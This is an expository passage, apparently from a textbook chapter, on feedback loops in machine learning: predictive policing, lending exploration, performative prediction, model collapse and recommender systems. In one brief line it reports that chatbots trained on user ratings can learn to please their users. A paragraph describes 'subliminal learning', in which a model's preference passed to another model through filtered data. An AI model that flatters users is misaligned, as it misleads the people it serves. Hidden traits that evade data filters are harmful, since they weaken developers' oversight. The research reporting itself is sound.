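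Biased records are enough to produce that result without a feedback loop. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac added an assumed 20% to the crimes observed wherever PredPol sent a patrol and fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecast. With the extra crimes included, the predicted gap between targeted and untargeted places grew steadily wider than it did without them. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), argues that the finding holds even if the estimates of drug use are wrong, because targeted patrols would make even a representative set of records unrepresentative. This is right about the mechanism, but it does not show how many extra crimes real officers find. The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, also points out that the study did not use predictions from an actual deployment.

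A feedback loop can also start without biased records. In simulations from 2022, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues produced hotspots from completely random crime data and blamed the choice of algorithm. Semsar and colleagues doubt that explanation. The simulated police always went to the ten top-ranked regions, so those regions got extra attention even if their forecasts were barely higher than the rest. The hotspots disappeared when Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback. The limited number of patrols may matter as much as the formula that ranks the regions.

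Semsar and colleagues' simulation compares PredPol with the older practice it was meant to improve, in which police map recent crimes and patrol the densest spots. Using crime records from Baltimore, they simulated 300 days of each method in eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven settings and had the smallest racial gap in patrols in five. But patrols became more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with six under maps of the past month's crime and three under maps based on a longer history.

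The direction of the racial bias also changed with the data. PredPol's patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all types of crime, but towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults. The simulation treats recorded crime as all crime and leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols, so it cannot forecast what would happen in Baltimore. Its results are still evidence against the common assumptions that returning to ordinary crime maps would remove the loop and that the loop always works against the same group.

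### What happened on real patrols

The best-known field evidence comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes to patrol in their spare time on shift. The map was chosen at random from either the algorithm's or a police analyst's, and the officers did not know which they had. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's.

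Arrests inside the boxes rose on the algorithm's days, from 33 to 61 in one division, 34 to 57 in another and 102 to 208 in the third. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing better boxes, which had two to three times as many reported crimes as the analysts'. Arrests per crime fell in one division and did not change significantly in the others. But this ratio is a weak check for selective observation, because an offence that officers discover on patrol would add to both arrests and crimes if the department logged it, and the ratio could stay the same.

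The trial is better evidence about the algorithm's immediate effect than about the feedback loop. Its inputs were burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims mostly report, so the setting was close to the harmless case in the urn model. It compared the software with analysts who may also have been biased. Because it alternated between them daily, it could not show effects that build up over years of using only one. The Markup adds that PredPol's founders did the analysis. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge the main limit and say that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system instead predicts arrests or discretionary offences.

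*Algorithmic Policing*, a working paper by Jabri (2023), comes closer to measuring the loop itself. In November 2019, a large American police force that she does not name changed the list of crimes it fed into PredPol, which changed the boxes its officers were told to patrol. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the instruction to patrol. With the instruction, serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes in each shift, or nearly 30%. Calls about gunfire roughly doubled, rising by about 0.5 per 1,000. Traffic incidents probably rose too, though the evidence is weaker, and the additional arrests in those incidents were disproportionately of Black people.

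The results suggest that one program can contain both balancing and reinforcing loops. Fewer burglaries mean fewer records, which lowers a box's rank and sends the patrol elsewhere. This balancing loop arises because the forecast changes behaviour as well as what the police observe (the subject of the next section). PredPol's inputs also included gunfire calls, so an increase in them keeps a box near the top of the list and forms a reinforcing loop. Jabri had no data on where patrol cars went and inferred their presence from the instructions.

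Some police forces may have had no feedback loop. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), officials in Plainfield said that they never used the system to direct patrols. If so, its predictions could not have affected which data the police collected. The studies of Los Angeles and of Jabri's unnamed city show that patrols change what gets recorded, which is one part of the feedback loop. Neither study follows a police force's patrols and records for long enough to show the runaway concentration that the urn model predicts.

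### Loans, jobs and the price of exploring

Selective observation is more severe for lenders and employers than in the urn model, where a rarely chosen area still gets an occasional visit. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a uniform threshold as the simplest rule for turning predictions into decisions. Such a threshold can exclude a whole group from observation at once.

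Suppose a repaid loan earns a lender $100 and a default costs it $900, so lending pays if more than 90% of borrowers repay. One group of applicants would repay 95% of the time, but because of a run of early defaults, the lender estimates 85%. It stops lending to them, so it gets no new repayment data and the estimate stays at 85%. If the lender had been too optimistic instead, it would have made the loans, seen the defaults and corrected its mistake. A component-level test on past borrowers would not reveal the pessimistic error, because the applicants the lender refused are not in the data.

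The direct remedy is *random exploration*, which means accepting by lottery a few people whom the model would reject. Say the lender approves 500 of the group's 10,000 applicants this way each year. If its low estimate was right, it loses an average of $50 per loan, or $25,000. If the true repayment rate is 95%, it earns $25,000 and learns the rate to within about two percentage points. It can then lend to all 10,000 and earn $500,000 a year. Because the lender set the lottery's odds, it also knows each applicant's chance of being accepted, which the Horvitz–Thompson weights require.

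The lottery harms some borrowers as well as the lender. If the estimate of 85% was right, about 75 of the 500 borrowers default. The lender can reduce the harm by running the lottery only among applicants just below the threshold, but then it learns nothing about a group that the model wrongly places far below the threshold. In some settings, any lottery is hard to defend. Courts learn who reoffends only among the people they release, but they could hardly release prisoners at random to improve a forecast.

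Sending police to places chosen at random would use patrol time in quiet places. In Jabri's data, the 8,224 boxes that the software flagged at least once in three years averaged 1.7 serious crimes per 1,000 boxes in each shift, compared with 9.3 in boxes flagged for that shift. A patrol sent at random to one of the 8,224 would therefore meet less than a fifth as much serious crime as one sent to a flagged box, and its officers might stop people they would otherwise have left alone. The Los Angeles trial randomized less, choosing each day between the algorithm's map and the analysts' map, both of which looked sensible. This was enough to compare the algorithm with the analysts, but the trial sent no patrols to places that were on neither map.

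## Retraining on data that earlier models have changed

In Jabri's study, the patrols that the software recommended reduced serious crime. The forecast therefore changed the crime it was meant to predict, and the next forecast would use the changed records. Weighting cannot correct for this, because the records do not show what would have happened without the patrols.

Something similar happens to text and images. Companies train language models on web text that includes the output of other language models. In both cases a model learns from data that earlier models have altered. Repeated retraining may correct the alteration or make it worse, depending mostly on how much of the data still comes from outside the loop.

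### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it changes the outcomes or data it is meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is called performative because saying it performs an apology.

Economists worried about such predictions long before machine learning existed. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins its history with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so prove itself wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose a candidate wins 30% of the vote plus half of whatever share a pollster forecasts. A forecast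 of 50% produces 55%, and a forecast of 70% produces 65%, but a forecast of 60% produces 60%. At least one such accurate forecast exists whenever the result changes without jumps as the forecast changes.

In machine learning, a model with many adjustable numbers, or parameters, takes the place of the single published figure. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes the model's influence with a *distribution map*, D(θ). For each model θ a company could deploy, the map gives the data the company would then collect. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

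To retrain, a company collects data while its current model is in use, then picks the model with the lowest average loss on those data. (Loss here is a score for prediction errors, not the deaths and injuries that safety engineers call losses.) If the result is the model the company already had, that model is a *stable point*, meaning that it has the lowest loss on the data its own use produces. An *optimal point* is a model with the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data its own use would produce.

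The company can check for stability with the data it has, but to check for optimality it would have to know what people would have done under models it never used.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, measures how strongly the loss function curves upwards around its minimum, and a higher value pins down the best model more tightly. The smoothness constant, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change. The sensitivity must be smaller than the strong convexity divided by the smoothness constant. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is an upper limit on the loop gain. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to about a thousandth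 of its original size or less.

When the condition fails, retraining can cycle between models without ever settling. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. A model that starts by forecasting 1 is retrained to forecast 0, then 1 again, and so on. A navigation app could behave like this if it sent every driver to whichever road was empty yesterday. But the theorem's condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a system that breaks it may still settle. The theorem also has little direct bearing on large neural networks, whose loss functions are not strongly convex.

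### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Suppose a bank charges a high interest rate to any group whose predicted default rate is above 20%. In one group, 30% of borrowers default at the high rate, but only 10% do at the low rate. A model that predicts 30% for this group will be right, and so will a model that predicts 10%. Retraining changes neither model, although the borrowers are much better off under the one that predicts 10%. Two stable points can exist here because the sudden jump in interest at 20% breaks the theorem's condition. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a model produces never contradict it.

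An optimal point can be undesirable too. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. A forecast of 83.3% is nearly 7 points too high, since the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. Yet its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the higher forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

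Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of lowering the error *steering*, as opposed to *learning*. A company that steers well makes people more predictable, which may not benefit them. The stable and optimal solutions get closer together as the model's influence weakens. Under conditions similar to those of the convergence theorem, the distance between a stable point and an optimal one is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

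### When the model's influence is strong

The 2021 theorem covers models with a weak influence on their data, but a platform's influence on what people watch is often strong. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) covers the case of strong influence, using the example of a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Quality is the *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model.

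Let *a* be the strength of the stable signal and *b* the strength of the model's influence. When it retrains, the platform can also add a penalty *d* on large predictions, a common technique called regularisation. The next model is then

next model = (*a* × stable signal + *b* × current model) / (1 + *d*)

If the process settles, the next model equals the current one, so both equal *a*/(1 + *d* − *b*) times the signal. Each round multiplies the distance from that point by *b*/(1 + *d*). The process therefore settles whenever the absolute value of *b* is smaller than 1 + *d*. With *a* = 0.2 and a first model that predicts zero for everything, the predictions develop as follows, in multiples of the signal:

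| *b* | *d* | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Settles at 0.40 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 5.19 | Grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.60 | Settles at 0.67 |

In the last row, the model's influence is six times as strong as the signal, and the penalty still controls it. The process also recovers when the first model's predictions are wrong. Suppose video A has a quality of 2 and video B a quality of 1, but the first model predicts 0 minutes for A and 3 for B. With *b* = 1.2 and *d* = 0.5, A overtakes B in the eighth round, and the predictions settle at 1.33 and 0.67. Without the penalty, B's lead would keep growing.

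With this penalty, the model ranks the two videos correctly, but visitors end up watching both for 50% longer than it predicts. Hardt therefore describes the stabilising effect as "directional, not absolute".

The platform can also drop the penalty and rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. The ranking then converges for any positive *b*, but slowly if *b* is large. If display accounts for 90% of clicks and quality for 10%, one measure of the remaining error (the tangent of half the angle between the model and the signal) shrinks by at least a tenth each round. That measure could take 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its starting value, or 11 years for a company that retrains twice a year.

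This result depends on several assumptions, including that the model's influence is equally strong for every video. Suppose instead that viewers of A are hard to sway (*b* = 0.5) and viewers of B are easily led (*b* = 1.2), with *d* = 0.5 for both. The predictions then settle at 0.4 for A and 0.67 for B, so the worse video stays on top permanently. Hardt also covers this case and notes that the final predictions may no longer align with the signal.

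Another assumption is that the model may make some cases rarer but never remove them from the data. A lender that refuses a whole group violates this assumption, so the result doesn't show a way out of the trap in the previous section. The basic theory also assumes that the platform has enough data to find the exact best model each round, and that watch time responds in proportion to the prediction. Hardt relaxes the assumption about proportional response for some yes-or-no outcomes, as long as the log-odds respond in proportion.

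Finally, retraining can settle on a stable result that is wrong. If victims in one district seldom go to the police, whatever the software predicts, that underreporting is part of the stable signal, and retraining will settle on it just as reliably as on quality.

If *b* is constant, a company can use the formula to calculate it from three successive versions of its model. In the last row of the table, the predictions rise by 0.133 and then by 0.107. The ratio of the second rise to the first is 0.8, and multiplying that by 1 + *d* gives a *b* of 1.2. This doesn't work if the audience is also changing for other reasons.

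### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When *b* is negative, a prediction makes the predicted outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that predict which patients will soon be readmitted. A high score leads staff to arrange extra care, and if the care works, the patient is not readmitted.

Suppose 40% of a group of heart patients would return to the hospital within a month without home visits. The first model, trained on old records, predicts this rate. The hospital arranges home visits for anyone with a predicted risk above 25%, and the visits cut the rate to 15%. A year later, an auditor compares the forecast with the outcome and concludes that the model exaggerates risk, although its forecast prompted the visits that lowered the rate, as the hospital intended.

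Retraining makes matters worse. The new model learns that only 15% of these patients are readmitted, so the group falls below the threshold and the visits stop. The readmission rate goes back up to 40%, the next model puts the group back above the threshold, the visits resume, and the cycle repeats, even though each model is accurate about the data it learned from.

Models that predict death can instead help make their predictions come true. Fybish and Susnjak describe how a high predicted chance of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the record shows a correct prediction. If the models were judged on accuracy, the readmission model would therefore score worse for preventing harm, while the mortality model would score better for contributing to it.

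One fix is to record what the hospital did for each patient and predict the risk *without* the extra care. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest something similar for loans, where a model could predict default at a given interest rate. But a hospital that visits everyone above the threshold has the lender's problem, since it never sees how high-risk patients fare without a visit. Assigning home visits by lottery would solve this, but some patients would be readmitted because they didn't get a visit. Staff could instead compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who are nearly alike except for the visit, but this shows little about the sickest patients.

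A hospital also has to decide what it wants from the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that staff can help them. The districts hope these predictions will turn out wrong, so they would do better to judge the programme by how many more pupils graduate than by how well the model forecasts.

### How rare cases disappear

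Generative models affect their successors' data more directly, because they produce some of it. *Model collapse* is the loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned about it in the *Nature* paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output has little resemblance to the original data and often very little variety.

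The main cause is sampling. Imagine a text of 1,000 words in which a dialect word appears once. A model learns every word's frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 words at random for the next model to learn from. The chance that the dialect word is missing from the new text is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. A word that made up 1% of the original would be missing only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the rare words disappear first.

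If the dialect word appears twice, its share doubles, but it can shrink again in the next generation. Once its count reaches zero, no later model can learn it. If the process goes on long enough, only one word remains, and each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original text. The dialect word therefore has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing. Larger samples slow this process but don't stop it.

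Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for bell curves. If each generation fits a curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous generation's curve, the spread shrinks to zero with probability 1. They name two further sources of error: imperfect training and models too simple to fit the data. Either can add to the damage or partly offset it.

Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. Training it further on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. The model then read each passage of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote the next 64, and its output became the training data for the next generation. Performance got clearly worse over the generations when they received none of the original text, but only slightly worse when each generation also received a random 10% of it.

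In response to one prompt about medieval church towers, the first model trained on machine-written text mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and the fifth wrote about something available in more than 100 languages. Over the generations, the models wrote more text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability. They also wrote some that it would never have produced, so they were accumulating errors while losing variety.

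The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in two ways. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for likely continuations. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that such methods produce too much common text even when the model is perfect. The researchers also discarded most or all of the human text at each generation, which a company has little reason to do.

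### Replacing data and accumulating it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that models collapsed when synthetic data replaced the real data, but not when they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it.

The example of the 1,000 words helps to explain why. With replacement, every generation adds about the same amount of random error to a word's frequency. After ten generations, the variance (the average squared error) is roughly ten times that of a model trained on the original text alone. With accumulation, the second batch is half of all the text, the third is a third, and so on, so each new batch matters less. The variance grows only as

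1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = 1.64

and never reaches twice its starting value. But nothing pulls the frequencies back towards the truth either. Like the urn with two colours, the process settles near wherever chance first took it.

Fresh human text can reduce the models' error, and Hardt works out how fast. If a share *r* of each round's data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the error is multiplied by 1 − *r* each round. If the company also keeps all the data from earlier rounds, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to *t*^(−*r*), where *t* is the number of rounds.

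| Fresh human share of new data | Rounds needed to halve the error if old data are discarded | Increase in total rounds needed to halve it if old data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 times |
| 25% | 3 | 16 times |
| 10% | 7 | 1,024 times |

Keeping old machine-written text therefore limits random error but also preserves old mistakes. The table makes discarding that text look better than it is, because Hardt assumes unlimited data in every round. His models therefore never lose a rare word by chance, and with no fresh text they do not change.

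Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, allow for limited samples and reach a compatible answer. In their set-up, new human and synthetic data arrive every round and the company keeps both. They prove that the model converges to the true distribution. After *t* rounds, its error shrinks at least as fast as *t* to the power of −*r* or −*p*, whichever is slower (up to a logarithm when the two are equal). Here *r* is the human share of the data and *p* is the rate at which the same kind of model would improve on clean data. If *p* is 0.5, a human share above 50% is enough to match the clean-data rate. Below 50%, the rate depends on the human share.

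One experiment retrained a language model with 125 million parameters over 50 rounds. Each round used 1,024 blocks of text, either taken from Wikipedia or written by the previous version of the model. With no real text, the variety of the model's output fell almost to zero and its predictions steadily worsened. With 10% real text, the model kept most of its variety and continued to improve at predicting text it had not seen. A test with images of handwritten digits gave a similar result: the model improved steadily only when some of the images were real.

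This test used new text for the 10% each time, whereas Shumailov and colleagues drew theirs from the same original set. The difference matters in the long run. Wang and colleagues note that in earlier work, reintroducing a small part of the original data slowed the decline but did not prevent eventual collapse.

Which people wrote the new text also matters. Wang and colleagues prove that if the fresh data have a constant bias, the model converges to the biased distribution. If the company gradually corrects the bias, the model can recover, but no faster than the correction. Their theorem does not directly cover cross-entropy, a loss function widely used to train language models, and they leave that case for future work.

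*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) examines the models behind many image generators, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. It finds that cutting this process short causes enough error by itself to make the models drift away from the real distribution, even when every round of training includes fresh data.

Some published claims are hard to reconcile with these results. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues cite earlier work for the view that 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, yet the model in Wang and colleagues' test improved with 90% synthetic data. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count at least four phenomena that researchers discuss under that name, from errors that grow without limit to output that shrinks to a few repeated forms. A model can learn less than it would have from clean data without coming close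 to producing gibberish.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. This is true of a closed loop, in which a lost word cannot return, but too strong for a loop that still receives human text, because a new writer can use the word again.

### Filtering data

A company can also try to remove machine-written text before training. This would work well if the company could recognise such text, but web pages are seldom labelled. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier studies show that collapse happens and describe its course, but none offers a procedure for deciding what to do with an unlabelled collection. Some developers can hide a statistical watermark in their models' output for later detection, but Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues note that few have adopted the technique.

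In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, Xiangyu Wang (2026) suggests that detectors might catch 85% of AI text but that perhaps only 12% of platforms use them, so they would remove only about a tenth of it. Wang treats contamination as an epidemic that passes back and forth between data collections and models, and that persists if its reproduction number is above 1. Wang estimates this number at 1.10 in an optimistic scenario, 2.62 in the central one and 6.63 in a pessimistic one. Better detection would lower it more than any other single change. Wang presents these figures as illustrations, and they rest on several guesses, so the ranking of remedies is more useful than the numbers.

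The same paper tests whether it helps to take the synthetic text from several models instead of one. In more than 1,000 training runs with GPT-2, a small, old language model, mixing sources helped slightly when all the text was synthetic, but not when half of it was human. A company therefore gains little from collecting a wider range of machine-written text if the human share stays the same.

*FORTIFAI* avoids the detection problem by changing the training instead of the data. Models tend to assign very high probabilities to text they generated themselves, so Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues exclude from training any token whose probability under the model is already above a threshold, such as 90%. In their experiments, the human share of the data fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages. Models trained this way could take in more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they started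 to collapse. The threshold has to be chosen carefully, because in a simple simulation with bell curves, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the loss of variety, but at 0.80 the spread could grow out of control.

Another kind of filtering keeps only the best machine-written text. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which sufficiently effective checks on synthetic data mitigated collapse. A company can check a computer program by running it, but it has no such test for a poem. But *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work from the same year in which biased selection made collapse faster. If the checker is biased towards typical examples, it removes the rare cases that sampling was already likely to lose.

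Some inherited traits may get past a filter. Xie and Hu describe experiments on *subliminal learning*, in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on the data acquired the preference, even after the researchers had filtered the data. The preference was passed on only when both models came from the same original model, which is often the case when a company trains a new version on the output of an old one.

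### What is known about models in use

None of these experiments measures collapse in a model that the public uses. Their language models are small, and the researchers set the share of synthetic data. Others have measured or estimated exposure to synthetic data. *FORTIFAI* cites an analysis that found synthetic images in LAION-5B, a large collection used to train many image generators. Xiangyu Wang cites a projection that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or modified. That figure is a poor measure of the share in a company's training data, since a page with one AI-edited sentence would count.

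Commercial developers seem to accumulate training data more than they replace it. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues point out that Meta trained the first three generations of its Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. Collections that grow this fast can hold much older human text alongside new material, which should protect models trained on them from the worst results seen in the laboratory.

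Companies also put text through many steps that the theory leaves out. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that people choose which AI output to publish and often edit it, and that developers then select the data and train the model further on human ratings. They say these steps could strengthen or weaken the effects of contamination.

Early collapse affects rare cases first, so good average scores can hide it, as they can in the voice assistant's accent loop. A model's average could rise because it improves at common questions, even as it gets worse at handling a minority dialect or an obscure disease. To notice the loss, a developer would have to test those cases separately and compare the results with those of earlier versions.

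The human share is becoming harder to define because many writers now draft with a model, correct the result and ask the model to polish it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such text is neither purely human nor purely synthetic, and their formula does not account for it. An edited draft may add new facts from its author but keep the model's phrasing, so training on it could update the next model's knowledge while narrowing its style.

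## Recommendation systems that learn from behaviour they influence

The video platform in Hardt's example gave its most prominent positions to the videos it expected people to watch, and those positions then increased the videos' viewing time. Many real platforms work in roughly this way. Their *recommendation systems* choose and rank items for each user, such as posts, songs or products. Users look at the first few and click on some of them. The platform logs the clicks, trains its next model on them and uses that model to rank the items again.

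A click depends partly on what the user wants and partly on what the platform showed them. A model that treats every click as a sign of preference therefore learns some of the previous model's recommendations along with users' tastes. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) studies the effects of this confounding.

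### Correcting for position

*Position bias* is people's tendency to click more on items near the top of a list, whatever the items' merits. Chaney and colleagues use a formula that approximates measured click rates, in which the item in *n*th place gets *n*^(−0.8) times the attention of the first. The second item therefore gets 57% as much attention as the first, and the tenth gets 16%.

Suppose a page lists two equally good items, and the top position draws 70% of the clicks. If item A starts on top, the log shows 700 clicks for A and 300 for B after 1,000 clicks. A model trained on these raw counts keeps A on top, where it gets about 70% of the next 1,000 clicks. The platform can correct the log by dividing each item's count by its position's share of clicks, which gives 1,000 for both A (700 / 0.7) and B (300 / 0.3). The same inverse weighting can correct police records for uneven patrols.

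| What users want | Clicks on A (top) and B (below) | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B equally | 700 and 300 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| B twice as much as A | 538 and 462 | 769 and 1,540 |
| A more than B, by 60 to 40 | 778 and 222 | 1,111 and 740 |

In the second row, A ranks above B in the raw log although users like B twice as much. Without the correction, B would have to be more than 2.3 times as appealing as A to overtake it.

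The platform can't measure the 70% from a log in which A is always on top, because A's lead might come from its quality rather than its place. If the platform swaps the two items at random for some visitors, it can separate the effect of the place from the effect of the item. The correction also gets noisy far down a list. In a place that draws 0.3% of clicks, three clicks count as 1,000, so one more click adds 333.

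The third row shows a more basic limit. Suppose the users had no preference at first, but A's months at the top gave them a real taste for it. The corrected counts of 1,111 and 740 describe their present taste accurately but don't show that the ranking produced it. Fybish and Susnjak call this kind of change *concept shift*, because the relation between a person's characteristics and their choices has changed. To detect it, the platform would need a comparison group that had spent those months with a different ranking.

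Old logs also make a poor component-level test. Scoring a new model by how well it predicts past clicks favours models that resemble the one in use when people clicked. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film site that bases its recommendations on patterns in many users' behaviour, so similar methods will probably do well on its widely used public data. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) cites a check against data from random recommendations, which found a strong correlation between the deployed model and new models trained or evaluated on its logs.

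### Eight versions of the same chart

People may also want an item because others chose it. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with a website, Music Lab, that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split into eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

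In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random arrangement. In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the group that saw no counts. Different songs also did well in different worlds. The best songs, as judged by the group without counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. This is *cumulative advantage*, in which a song that gets ahead, perhaps by luck, gains more downloads because it is ahead.

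The second experiment listed the songs in one column, with the most downloaded at the top, which made it a very simple recommendation system. Inequality and unpredictability both increased. The new layout made the counts more noticeable and also gave popular songs the best places, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But the first experiment arranged the songs randomly, so position gave popular songs no advantage, and correcting for it would not have removed the inequality.

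Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it. Managers of a real platform can see from their logs that many people chose a hit song, but they have only one history and can't check in seven other worlds whether the song would have succeeded again.

### Simulated users

Chaney and colleagues simulated the whole loop with 100 users whose preferences never changed. They compared four common types of recommendation system with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on each user's true preferences. They measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had used by the number at least one had used. Two people who had each watched ten films, five of them the same, would score 5/15, or one third.

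When the systems trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference then faded. When the systems retrained at every step, the difference kept growing, and the recommendations did not become more useful. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose behaviour had moved closest to that of their nearest match. In a preliminary test, weighting the data made users less alike and the recommendations more useful.

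Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the users' interests change too. In one simple version, each showing of an item changes the user's interest in it as follows:

next interest = (1 + *k*) × current interest + *b*

When *b* is zero, an interest of 1 grows to 11.5 after 50 showings if *k* is 0.05, and falls to 0.08 if *k* is −0.05. Jiang and colleagues focus on cases where interest grows without limit, and ask how a platform could slow that growth.

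A more accurate model can drive a user's interests to extremes faster. In a simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a system showed five items at a time, and the user's interest in an item shifted slightly with each click or missed click. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's interests drove them to extremes faster than systems that had to learn from clicks. Random recommendations produced the slowest drift but did not stop it. Some random exploration could speed up the drift by helping the system find the items that engaged the user most. Jiang and colleagues suggest steadily adding new items so that the platform can limit how often it shows any one of them.

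The two simulations make almost opposite assumptions about repetition. Chaney and colleagues assume that an item loses value with each use, so they let each user choose it only once. Jiang and colleagues assume that showing an item again can keep strengthening the user's interest. Either can be true, since people tire of a song but may develop a lasting taste for its genre. Neither study measured how real people respond to repetition, and whether a runaway loop occurs in the second simulation depends on that response.

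### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers have tested real responses mainly on social media, where many people worry that ranked feeds make politics more hostile. They usually measure *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, with warmth often rated from 0 to 100.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one of several experiments that academics conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election. The experiment included 23,377 Facebook users and lasted three months. For the treated group, Facebook moved posts from friends, pages and groups with similar politics further down the feed. These posts fell to 36% of what the group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including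 affective polarisation. Users slightly offset the change by engaging with a higher proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw.

Other experiments in the same year changed different features. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their politics. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that showing people fewer reshared posts in an experiment did not reduce polarisation either.

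Engagement ranking may make people feel worse. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites an observational study by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which Twitter users felt angry or sad when they viewed political tweets recommended by the platform. A click is therefore a poor sign that someone is glad to have seen a post. Ratings have problems too. For example, chatbots trained on them can learn to please their users.

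Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange posts on X, formerly Twitter, without the platform's cooperation. The study had 1,256 participants, all in the United States, during the summer of 2024, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Moving posts with antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up the feed increased affective polarisation, and moving them down reduced it. The reduction was 2.1 points after ten days, according to Stray and colleagues.

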